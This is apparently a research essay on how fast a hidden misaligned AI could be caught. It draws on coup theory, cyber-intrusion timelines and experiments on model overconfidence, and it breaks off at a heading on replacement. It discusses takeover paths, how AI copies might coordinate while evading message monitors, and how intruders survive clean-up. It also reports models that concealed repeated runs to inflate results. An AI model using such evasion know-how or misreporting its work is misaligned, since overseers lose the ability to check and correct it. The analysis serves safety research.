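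The success rate also leaves out plots that ended before any coup attempt, even though stopping a plot early is the best result a government can hope for. Powell and Thyne exclude these plots because newspapers often miss them and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* tries to count them, and lists 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. The success rate is 54 per cent without the conspiracies and 41 per cent if every conspiracy counts as a failure. The true rate is probably lower still, because no list includes plots that were dropped before anyone found out.

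The dataset also leaves out slow takeovers. Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups, in which a sitting leader seized extra powers. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes the gradual kind in AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), using Venezuela as an example. It was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, but nobody can name the day it changed. A dataset of dated events cannot include such a case, even though it is the closest human parallel to a quiet capture.

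### Why soldiers join

The political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed officers who had been on either side of coups in Ghana. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) recounts that most told him their politics had little to do with their choice. They wanted to keep themselves and their soldiers alive, so they joined the side they expected to win. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Singh rejects both the older view that a coup is a battle, which the faster and more competent side wins, and the view that it is a violent election, in which officers support the side they agree with.

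Singh therefore calls a coup a coordination game, a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted from the book in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He analyses it with a standard game called the battle of the sexes, in which two players want different things but would both rather agree than clash. Suppose two colonels each command a regiment in the capital. Colonel A wants the coup to succeed, and Colonel B wants the government to survive. The numbers below are illustrative, and higher is better.

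| | B backs the coup | B backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| A backs the coup | A gets 3, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |
| A backs the government | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

If the colonels choose different sides, their regiments fight and both lose. If they choose the same side, neither gains by switching alone, so the game has two stable outcomes. Which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. Let q be the probability, in B's mind, that A will back the coup. Backing the coup is then worth 2q to B, and backing the government is worth 3(1 − q). B joins the coup if

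2q > 3(1 − q), or q > 0.6

So the plotters only have to make B more than 60 per cent sure that A is already on their side, whether or not B thinks the coup is a good idea.

This explains why plotters seize radio stations, and why Singh thinks they should broadcast that they have won rather than explain their grievances. Davidson describes another trick from the book. The plotters call a meeting of senior commanders and tell them that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup. Each commander sees that nobody objects and concludes that the others must be in on it. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the other soldiers dislike the plotters, as long as those soldiers don't know how many others feel the same.

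Rank matters for the same reason. Singh's data cover 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, and 238 of them succeeded. He separates attempts led from the top (usually by generals), from the middle (majors to colonels) and from the bottom (captains and below), and finds that higher-ranking leaders are more likely to succeed. Albrecht and colleagues, who sort plotters by whether they belong to the political elite, also find that coups from the top succeed much more often. Generals do better even though colonels command the fighting units, which suggests that firepower matters less than the ability to call other officers together.

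In a coup, then, N is the moment when enough armed people believe the matter is settled. A government can delay that moment by speaking, even from a weak position. In Singh's account of Moscow in 1991, as summarised by Orbach, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. Yeltsin's side spread the story that soldiers were deserting in great numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament at the last minute.

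Critics think Singh underrates loyalty. Orbach notes that seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and the theory fits some other countries less well. In February 1936 junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and undecided generals were starting to think the revolt might succeed. Then the emperor ordered the army to put it down, and hardly any soldiers would defy a man they considered divine. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, raises a similar problem with one of the Ghanaian cases. The plotters of 1967 controlled the message well but failed because loyal mid-level officers arrested them.

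The table can account for loyalty. If Colonel B values the government's survival at 30 instead of 3, B joins the coup only when more than 94 per cent sure that A has joined. A broadcast can sway people who mainly want to be on the winning side, but it has to be extremely convincing to sway anyone else.

### Spain, Turkey and South Korea

On 23 February 1981, at 6.23 p.m., Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 Civil Guards into the Spanish parliament and took the deputies and the government hostage. In Valencia, a general declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into the streets. Soldiers occupied the state broadcaster for part of the evening. King Juan Carlos, whom many officers regarded as their commander, spent those hours telephoning the regional generals, several of whom had not committed themselves. Around midnight another plotter, General Alfonso Armada, proposed to lead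 a government of all parties, but Tejero refused because it would include the left. The king condemned the coup on television at 1.14 a.m. The tanks in Valencia withdrew before dawn, and Tejero surrendered around noon.

Turkey's plotters planned to move at three in the morning on 16 July 2016, when most people would be asleep. An officer reported them to the intelligence service the afternoon before, so they started that evening instead. By about ten they had blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus in Istanbul, and about an hour later the prime minister said on television that part of the army was acting illegally. Shortly after midnight soldiers made a state television presenter announce that the army had taken power. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had left his holiday hotel before soldiers came for him, and at about 12.25 he appeared on a private channel by video call and asked people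 to go out into the streets. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the opposition parties condemned the coup. By morning most of the plotters had given up, and about 250 people besides them had died.

In South Korea the president himself was the plotter, so the attempt falls outside Powell and Thyne's definition. Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10.25 p.m. on 3 December 2024, and a decree banning political activity took effect at 11 p.m. Police blocked the gates of the National Assembly, but members climbed over the fence. Special forces landed by helicopter shortly before midnight and broke into the building. Commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag the members out. Under the constitution a president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it, and at about 1 a.m. the 190 members who had got inside voted unanimously to do so. Yoon complied at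 about 4.30 a.m. The Constitutional Court, which removed him from office in April 2025, said the vote was possible partly because soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

People recognised all three attempts almost at once, because plotters who have to win over undecided soldiers must announce the coup. The speed of the response varied. The Spanish king needed nearly seven hours to reach the whole country, which was soon enough because the generals were still waiting. Erdoğan took about two and a half hours, helped by a leak that had ruined the plotters' timing and by a media system too large for them to silence. The Korean Assembly was as quick because the constitution already specified what it had to do, but soldiers were still in the building before the vote.

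Those three coups failed, but a successful one in Niger shows how little time there can be. On 26 July 2023 the presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum, and the news was public by that evening. The next day the army command declared its support for the coup, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed, almost exactly as Singh's theory predicts. On 30 July the regional bloc ECOWAS threatened to use force unless the plotters restored Bazoum within a week. The plotters ignored the deadline and kept power. D came on the first day and N probably on the second, but R was more than a week.

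*Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations playbook, says that foreign governments trying to reverse a coup usually need to act quickly and decisively. It also warns that formally declaring a coup too early can turn a shaky attempt into a successful one. If expectations decide the outcome, officials who announce that a coup can't be stopped may cause it to succeed.

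### Rival armed forces

Many rulers protect themselves by keeping presidential guards or militarised police outside the army's command, a practice the political scientist Erica De Bruin calls counterbalancing. Her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) uses data on the security forces of 110 countries to study it. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), she writes that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, but that the army's resentment can provoke new attempts. Attempts against such rulers are also more likely to grow into civil wars.

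De Bruin concluded that counterbalancing the military with rival forces works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist a coup, rather than by making it harder for plotters to coordinate across forces. The conclusion rests on 16 case studies and statistical evidence, according to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d'État*.

The colonels' game shows why that leads to both results. Suppose B commands a presidential guard that the plotters would disband. Joining a successful coup is now worth 0 to B, and fighting it is worth 1, because the guard might win. B will back the government whatever A does. If A understands this, A stays loyal and the coup never starts. If A misjudges B or has already moved, the two forces fight.

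The evidence has weaknesses. A review published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) agrees with De Bruin in doubting that counterbalancing prevents coup attempts, but it also questions whether her result on the success of those attempts would hold if measured in other ways. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) supports her result, finding that plotters who capture the leader are more likely to succeed and that a presidential guard makes capture less likely.

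Because Bazoum's guard in Niger was best placed to protect him, it was also best placed to detain him, and its commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, took his place. Three years later Tchiani faced a revolt himself. Attackers struck the palace, the state broadcaster and the airport, which the Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger* (2026) describes as the three usual targets in the region. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) describes several hours of fighting in the capital. Tchiani survived with the help of Russia's Africa Corps, according to Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup* (2026). A foreign force whose presence depends on the ruler has less reason to join whichever side seems to be winning.

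A company that uses one AI system to guard against another is also counterbalancing. If De Bruin is right, the guard must be a separate system and must also prefer resisting to going along when the other system appears to be winning. If the guard itself has the hidden goal, it will have unusually good access, as Bazoum's guard did.

### When the followers are machines

A coup leader depends on people who can refuse an order or report the plot, as happened in Seoul and in Turkey. In their report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection against coups. The plotters they consider are human, such as a head of state or the leaders of an AI company.

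Davidson gives the example of the American armed forces. Their members are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be, so a president who wanted to seize power would get little help from them. If robots replaced soldiers, current law might allow the government to build them to obey the president alone. AI could also replace the civilians whose cooperation a new regime needs. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because too much of society would not work with it. With capable enough AI, that government might not have needed their cooperation.

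Much of this applies to an AI acting for itself. It would need even fewer people than a human plotter, since its own copies could do the work. Like a plotter who builds secretly loyal AIs, it would benefit from systems whose real aims nobody else knew. It might not need many of them. Davidson estimates that 10 per cent of AIs being secretly loyal to the plotter could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a crisis. Developers might well train an AI to stop work when it receives conflicting orders, because that seems cautious, but in a coup its inaction would help whoever moves first.

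Every plotter in these cases had a recognised place in a chain of command, which the AI would lack. Yoon's troops went to the Assembly because their president had sent them. As long as armies consist mostly of people, the AI would have to forge orders or work through a human ally, because few soldiers would knowingly take orders from an AI acting on its own. Soldiers can expose a forged order by phoning the supposed sender, unless the AI controls the phone system.

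A human plotter might also do the hardest part of a takeover for a misaligned AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with the means of doing so, and could not easily keep other humans around to control it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. At first this would look like an ordinary coup, so people would resist the human plotter instead of the AI.

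An AI without human followers could also avoid the public phase that gave the king, Erdoğan and the Assembly their chance. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* quotes De Bruin's observation that plotters who can coordinate extensively in advance need no visible troop movements and "simply announce that they have taken power". Human plotters rarely manage this because any recruit might inform on them, a risk that copies of one AI with a shared goal may not face. If each of 50 recruits has a 2 per cent chance of informing, the plot has only about a 36 per cent chance of staying secret.

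But copies of an AI still have to coordinate. In the colonels' game, a copy that acts while the others keep working gets nothing, and probably exposes them all. Before it acts, it needs to know that enough others will join, and when. If the copies exchange messages, people or other AIs may read them. If monitoring has a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching each incriminating message, a plot that needs 1,000 messages has a 37 per cent chance of escaping notice, and one that needs 5,000 has less than a 1 per cent chance. The incidents of 2026 are early evidence of how visible such coordination is in practice.

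The copies could try to coordinate without messages. Each might reason that the others think as it does and will therefore make the same decision. They would still have to choose the same moment, though they may see different things because one is processing invoices while another is writing code. A war or a large power cut could serve as a signal, as a radio broadcast does for soldiers, but some copies might miss it and others might act on a false signal.

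The people who run the computers can also control much of what each copy reads, an advantage that governments facing a coup seldom have. They can test a copy by sending it a message that appears to come from another copy and says the others have already joined. A copy that knows about such tests has a reason to ignore the message even when another copy really sent it.

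## What the timelines of cyber campaigns show

People who break into a computer network usually gain by staying hidden, whereas coup plotters have to show themselves to win over undecided soldiers. Investigators can often work out afterwards when an intruder got in, so they can measure how long the intruder went unnoticed. These measurements apply most directly to activity in computer networks, where a misaligned AI would probably do much of its early preparation.

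### How long intruders stay unseen

Dwell time is how long an intruder is in a network before being detected. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by the Google-owned security firm, puts the median dwell time in 2025 at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans working undercover as IT staff at foreign companies.

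The difference depends largely on what the intruders want. Ransomware gangs lock up data and have to reveal themselves to demand payment, and in 44 per cent of ransomware cases the victim learned of the break-in from the attacker. Across all cases, victims found the first evidence themselves 52 per cent of the time, outsiders told them 34 per cent of the time, and attackers told them 14 per cent of the time. An AI preparing in secret would have the same reasons as a spy to stay hidden, so 122 days is a better guide to its dwell time than 14 days.

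Intruders spread far faster than defenders notice them. The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first computer to another. For criminal groups in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest case took 27 seconds. The average intruder was 65 per cent faster than a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* (2026). The 14 days defenders take to notice an intruder is about 700 times as long as the average breakout time. This ratio is rough because the two figures come from firms that studied different cases, but it would have to be hundreds of times too high before defenders could expect to find an intruder still on the first computer.

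Dwell-time statistics also leave out every intrusion that nobody has found. Suppose people eventually discover 60 of 100 intrusions, and those 60 have a median dwell time of 14 days. If we rank all 100 by length and put the undiscovered ones last, the middle case is the 50th, which lasted longer than about five-sixths of the discovered cases. The true median could then be months. Nobody knows what share of intrusions people discover, but if it is less than half, the typical intrusion is never found, and we can learn little about it from the median of the discovered ones.

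The yearly figures can also make defenders look worse when they have improved. If investigators get better at finding old, well-hidden intrusions, the median rises. Mandiant attributes the latest rise mostly to long espionage and North Korean cases, but we can't tell from this whether there were more of them or investigators caught more.

### Four campaigns

Individual campaigns show more clearly what happens between entry and removal.

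| Campaign | Entry | Detection | Who noticed | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | September 2019 | December 2020 | FireEye, a security firm | The intruders withdrew their code from SolarWinds in June 2020, but its customers did not know to look for them until December |
| Volt Typhoon | 2019 or earlier in some networks | Made public in May 2023, with more victims in February 2024 | US agencies and private firms | Still under way nine months after the first announcement |
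| NotPetya | By May 2017 | 27 June 2017 | Victims, when their computers stopped working | Too late to save the data |
| AI-run espionage | Before mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic, which made the AI | Anthropic banned accounts over ten days, but other teams may have kept access |

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose software other organisations use to manage their networks. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, by the US Congress's watchdog, GAO, describes how Russia's foreign intelligence service entered the company's systems, did a dry run, and from February 2020 hid its code in the software. Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023) reports that in late May 2020 the US Justice Department noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial copy but did not understand what it had found. iTnews' *Researchers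 detail SolarWinds code injection attack* recounts that the intruders removed their code from the company's systems in June, and that SolarWinds itself learned of the attack only on 12 December. CCDCOE's *SolarWinds (2020)* records that the United States and Britain publicly blamed Russian intelligence on 15 April 2021, and that Russia denied responsibility.

If D includes the time needed for attribution, it came about 19 months after entry. Nobody noticed anything for more than eight months, the only delay that better sensors would have shortened. It took another six and a half months for anyone to understand the evidence, and four more for governments to publicly name the culprit, though they may have known privately sooner.

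Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the United States says works for the Chinese state. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, found that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. Its victims included water, energy, transport and communications companies. Once inside, it did very little except check, sometimes over several years, that it could still get in. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a future crisis or war.

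NotPetya did its damage much faster. By May 2017, hackers from Russian military intelligence had broken into the company that made a popular Ukrainian accounting program, and a small attack through the same company that month hit 134 victims. The hackers sent out NotPetya on 22 June and activated it on 27 June. It spread almost instantly and disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine, irreversibly destroying their data. Detection and the point of no return for the data came together, so nearly all the time to prevent the loss came before the attack was visible. The attack cut Ukraine's economic output that year by about 0.5 per cent, which left the country as a whole still far from its own point of no return.

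In the fourth campaign, a group used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the detailed work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes.

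Each request looked legitimate on its own, but Anthropic detected the campaign because the activity went on for so long. The hackers were running Claude on Anthropic's service, so the company could see their requests and cut off their accounts. It could not have seen requests to copies running on servers it didn't control.

### Speed, intensity and control

If hackers can hide for years and do damage in an afternoon, it might seem that they could defeat a country whenever they liked. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), explains why they have not. Hackers depend on systems that other people designed, and a victim who discovers them can usually shut them out. He argues that this forces them to trade off three things:

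- speed, or how soon after starting work they produce an effect
- intensity, which combines how badly they hurt each target with how many targets they hit
- control over the systems they enter and over what happens when they interfere with them

Hackers who rush learn less about how a target works, so they make more mistakes and are more likely to be detected. They may also have to settle for easier and less important targets. A more intense attack needs access to more systems, or to more sensitive ones. Each new system gives someone another chance to notice the attack, and avoiding notice takes time. To keep an attack under control, hackers have to study at length how each system will respond, and they usually have to limit how far the attack can spread. The Stuxnet worm was carefully controlled and physically destructive, but it took about five years to develop.

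Maschmeyer tested the theory on five operations against Ukraine that he attributes to Russian-sponsored hackers.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What went wrong for the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers failed shortly before a presidential election | Officials restored them from backups within 20 hours |
| Regional power companies, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power | Staff restored it within 6 hours by switching to manual control |
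| Kyiv power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of the capital lost power | Staff restored it in 75 minutes, and a basic error prevented lasting damage |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | It spread to 65 countries and hit a Russian state oil company |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets disrupted, reversibly | It was too small to matter |

The pattern fits the theory, but these are only five operations against one country, and Maschmeyer attributes four of them to the same group. The preparation times also overlap, because he counts the 19 months for the first attack on the grid and the 31 months for the later Kyiv attack from the same starting point. The second attack therefore took only 12 more months. His rating of BadRabbit as well controlled is debatable, since 65 per cent of its victims were in Russia.

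Luck also helped the attackers. All the power companies attacked in 2015 had discovered the intruders months before the blackout, but none of them reported it or acted on it. The Justice Department also had evidence in time in 2020 and didn't use it.

Healey objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that Maschmeyer had overlooked several key factors when he concluded that cyber operations have limited use. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that the trade-offs apply to any operation that relies on secretly exploiting someone else's system. He also argued that such operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. A bid for power would be as important as any goal, but it might not be urgent for an AI that expected to last for years.

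### Whether AI labour loosens the trade-offs

The trade-offs between speed, damage and control apply to an attacker with a given amount of skill and labour. An attacker with more of both could improve all three, though improving one would still mean giving up some of the others. AI could provide a great deal of both skill and labour.

Speed should improve most, because much of the delay comes from studying unfamiliar systems and writing code. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute describes a simulated attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

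AI labour could also make large attacks easier to control. NotPetya reached so many computers because it spread automatically, and its makers could not control it after releasing it. A thousand copies of an AI could instead study a thousand networks and tailor an attack to each.

But more targets still mean more chances of discovery. Suppose each victim has the same independent chance p of noticing the intruder. The chance that none of n victims notices is

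(1 − p)ⁿ

To have an even chance of staying hidden from all 10 victims, an AI could face at most a 6.7 per cent chance of detection by each. With 1,000 victims, that chance would have to be below 0.07 per cent. An AI that attacked a hundred times as many networks would therefore have to be roughly a hundred times harder to spot in each. Copies that behaved alike would probably all go unnoticed more often than this calculation suggests. But once investigators could recognise one copy, they would know what to look for in the other 999 networks.

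The AI Security Institute's test provides almost no evidence about this risk, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once it had access, but that its chances against well-defended ones were unknown.

Control over physical effects may improve least. Even after 31 months of preparation, the hackers in Kyiv made a mistake they might have caught if they could have rehearsed on the real grid. AIs make mistakes too. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so its operators had to check everything. Better models will probably do this less, but care alone won't let a model predict how an unfamiliar power station will react. Maschmeyer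 expected AI to give attackers more control over large operations and defenders better ways to detect them, leaving the basic trade-off in place. He wrote that in 2021, well before any model could do what Mythos Preview did.

### What changed in 2026

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June. It separated two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software, and exploiting a known flaw to make a system do something it shouldn't. On an index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of that trend.

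Epoch AI found it much harder to judge how much the model improves the search for flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered selected organisations up to $100 million of free use to secure their software, so some of the increase may come from more searching rather than a better tool. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model may help mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious, which would save human experts time.

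The model also got better at attacking industrial systems. In the AI Security Institute's first evaluation, it failed a simulated attack on such a system because it got stuck on the ordinary computers it had to get through to reach the machinery. Epoch AI reports that the version released to selected organisations completed the simulation in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all of theirs. AI may therefore shorten the step from office computers to machinery, which took the hackers in Ukraine many months.

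Defenders can use the same skills, and they have the advantage that they can search their own code before anyone attacks it. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that models such as Mythos Preview did the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks. But finding a flaw protects users only once someone writes a fix and they install it. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates that attackers now exploit a flaw seven days before a fix exists, on average. Installing fixes faster cannot prevent those first attacks, though finding the flaws first could. Faster installation would still shorten the time that attackers can use a known flaw, and by Axelrod and Iliev's reasoning that would push a hidden AI to use its advantages sooner.

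So far there is good evidence that AI helps both attackers and defenders work faster, but little on whether it helps defenders notice intruders sooner. In 2025 organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves more often than the year before (52 per cent of cases, up from 43), but median dwell time rose. CrowdStrike counted 89 per cent more attacks by AI-using adversaries that year, while Mandiant thought most successful break-ins still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. These figures predate Mythos Preview, so dwell times in 2025 may be a poor guide to those in 2027.

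### Access without control of the physical world

In W = N − (D + R), D is more than 1,800 days for the long-lived Volt Typhoon footholds. The United States did not lose its water and power in that time, so an intruder needs more than time to win. Investigators had confirmed one case in which the group reached a control system and was in a position to move to another. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 needed another 14 months after finding a way into the control systems to learn how to operate the equipment, and staff restored power in an evening.

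Intruders can therefore keep hidden access for years without getting close to the point of no return. In these cases the contestable phase began at discovery, because the intruders had not yet got what they wanted. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI that went unnoticed for six months must already have won.

These cases are only limited grounds for comfort. Volt Typhoon was waiting for a crisis that had not come, so we know that it did not attack but not how much damage it could have done. Discovery might also cause an intruder to act at once. Ukraine's power companies recovered quickly because they still had staff who could run old equipment by hand, and a more automated grid might lack both those staff and the manual switches they used.

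Attackers are also learning to interfere with recovery. Mandiant reports that ransomware gangs now destroy backups and lock defenders out of their own emergency accounts before demanding money. An AI that did the same to power companies and governments could greatly increase R without hiding any longer. All four campaigns served people who wanted secrets, disruption or an advantage in a future war, while an AI acting for itself might want permanent control. The incidents of 2026, including the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, are more direct evidence about AI agents.

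### Proving that an intruder has gone

Defenders who discover an intruder still have to remove it. They can restore a service within hours, but may need far longer to be reasonably sure that nobody is still inside. Mandiant found that intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies a hidden way back into a network, lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations keep records of network activity for only 90 days. If they discover an intruder after 393 days, they have lost the records of its first ten months and may be unable to tell how it got in or what else it reached.

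Some intruders delete records themselves, and others use real employees' accounts so that their activity looks like ordinary work. Kutscher adds that BRICKSTORM routinely survives standard clean-up and restarts, and sits on devices where investigators may find few traces of it.

A clean search is therefore only partial evidence. Let r be the chance that an intruder remains after a clean-up, and m the chance that later searches would miss it. If those searches find nothing, the chance that it is still there is

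rm / (rm + 1 − r)

Suppose r, the chance that an intruder remains before any search, is 50 per cent, and each search catches a remaining intruder 80 per cent of the time. After one clean search, the chance that an intruder remains falls to 17 per cent, and after three independent clean searches it falls to less than 1 per cent. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that a remaining intruder is hiding somewhere the searches don't cover, the chance that one remains never falls below about 9 per cent, however often people repeat the searches. To lower it further, they have to search new places or replace the equipment.

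Hackers can also pass their access to someone else before defenders act. Anthropic found signs that the hackers using Claude had handed their access to other teams. Banning their accounts stopped them from using Claude, but it could not remove the access they had already gained to victims' networks. Mandiant reports that the median time between one criminal group gaining access and another receiving it fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

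If the intruder were an AI rather than a person using one, people could remove it permanently by deleting every copy, whereas a state's hackers can lose all their access and try again the next day. People would have to find all the copies, including any rogue deployment, meaning copies running without the knowledge or authority of the people responsible for them. A capable model needs far more computing power than a program like BRICKSTORM, and investigators could look for that heavier use. But any copy they missed could make others and avoid methods that had already failed.

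This makes it hard to say when R ends. Mandiant notes that organisations that can't establish how far an intruder got may have to assume the worst and tell their customers so. A government that suspected hidden copies of an AI in its power companies might also have to assume the worst and rebuild their networks on new equipment, without ever learning whether the old networks had contained any copies.

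## Experiments on whether AI models overreach, resist replacement and act together

Researchers can already test for some of the tendencies that would affect whether a hidden misaligned AI bids for power too early and whether other AIs join it. Experiments since 2025 have measured how often current models overrate themselves, resist replacement and copy one another's misconduct.

### How well models judge their own chances

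In titotal's first-mover model, the AI that most overrates its chances attacks first. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested models for overconfidence by asking them to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, though most could tell easy tasks from hard ones better than chance.

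The same researchers then added a penalty for failure, offering each model nine contracts in turn that paid a dollar for a solved task and took a dollar for a failed one. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect judgment would earn 50 cents a contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious after some losses and was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no money. All the models chose roughly rationally given their stated odds of success, but those odds were too high, so an AI can weigh a gamble sensibly and still take it too soon.

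The gap can be large on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software problems, then asked fresh copies of the models to review the finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
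| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

If an AI waited until it believed it had a 73 per cent chance of taking power, and was as overconfident as GPT-5.2-Codex, it would fail about two times in three.

The models also tended to make the same mistake. In 87 per cent of cases, all three agreed before starting on whether they would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. In the first-mover model, such a shared bias makes the first attempt happen earlier.

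Models don't reliably notice that they are failing, either. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that models halfway through long tasks had an average confidence of 77 per cent but an actual success rate of 31 per cent. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 was underconfident instead. Three-quarters of the way through, its estimate of success had fallen to 17 per cent, below its true success rate. Its confidence had dropped about as much on the tasks it went on to solve as on those it failed. An AI whose bid for power was going badly might therefore carry on until people noticed, whereas one that judged its chances better would have stopped and hidden the evidence.

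### Whether better models judge better

Newer models still overrate their work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2, on 26 engineering tasks such as designing an aircraft. The models had between 4 and 18 hours for each task and some example cases to practise on. The researchers scored the work on hidden cases and asked each model to forecast its score. All fourteen forecast too high, by an average of 21 points on a scale where 100 is roughly the best attainable result. The ranges they gave as 80 per cent likely to contain the true score did so only 55 per cent of the time.

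The models' forecasts were furthest off when the hidden cases differed most from the examples. On two tasks that required software to work on unfamiliar machines or in unfamiliar regions, the models forecast scores of 75 to 82 but got 24 to 33. In half of all runs, the model mentioned that its work might not carry over to new cases, but its forecasts in those runs were just as inflated. More checking didn't help, because the models' checks resembled the examples they already had. An AI making a bid for power would face the same problem, because it could practise parts of the bid but could never rehearse all of it against real governments.

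Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are better calibrated. In the 2025 tests, each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the last, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that larger models judged their chances of success better on standard tasks but remained badly miscalibrated on hard ones. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that frontier models predicted their own behaviour no better than small models did.

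Training can improve calibration, however. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), small models rewarded for accurate forecasts in two text-based environments learned to recognise earlier which tasks they would fail. Developers have a commercial reason to train larger models this way, because customers want agents that can detect when they need help.

These results suggest that AIs like today's are more likely to bid for power prematurely and less likely to strike decisively. Humans could lose that advantage as developers fix the ordinary product fault behind it. The tests also measure only how a model judges a task it is given, not whether it would want power.

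### Overstating results to other people

A model can also judge its work correctly but describe it to people as better than it is. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method for training AI models that would match a recent human invention neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time. Adjusted for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's achieved none.

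Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the result. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also made the methods sound more original than they were. Owen and Bye do not claim to know how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

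This result is more relevant to quiet capture than to premature attempts. Epoch AI's researchers found the problems because they checked everything themselves. In Christiano's scenario, people can no longer check, and reports like these would make everything seem to be going well.

### How models react to replacement

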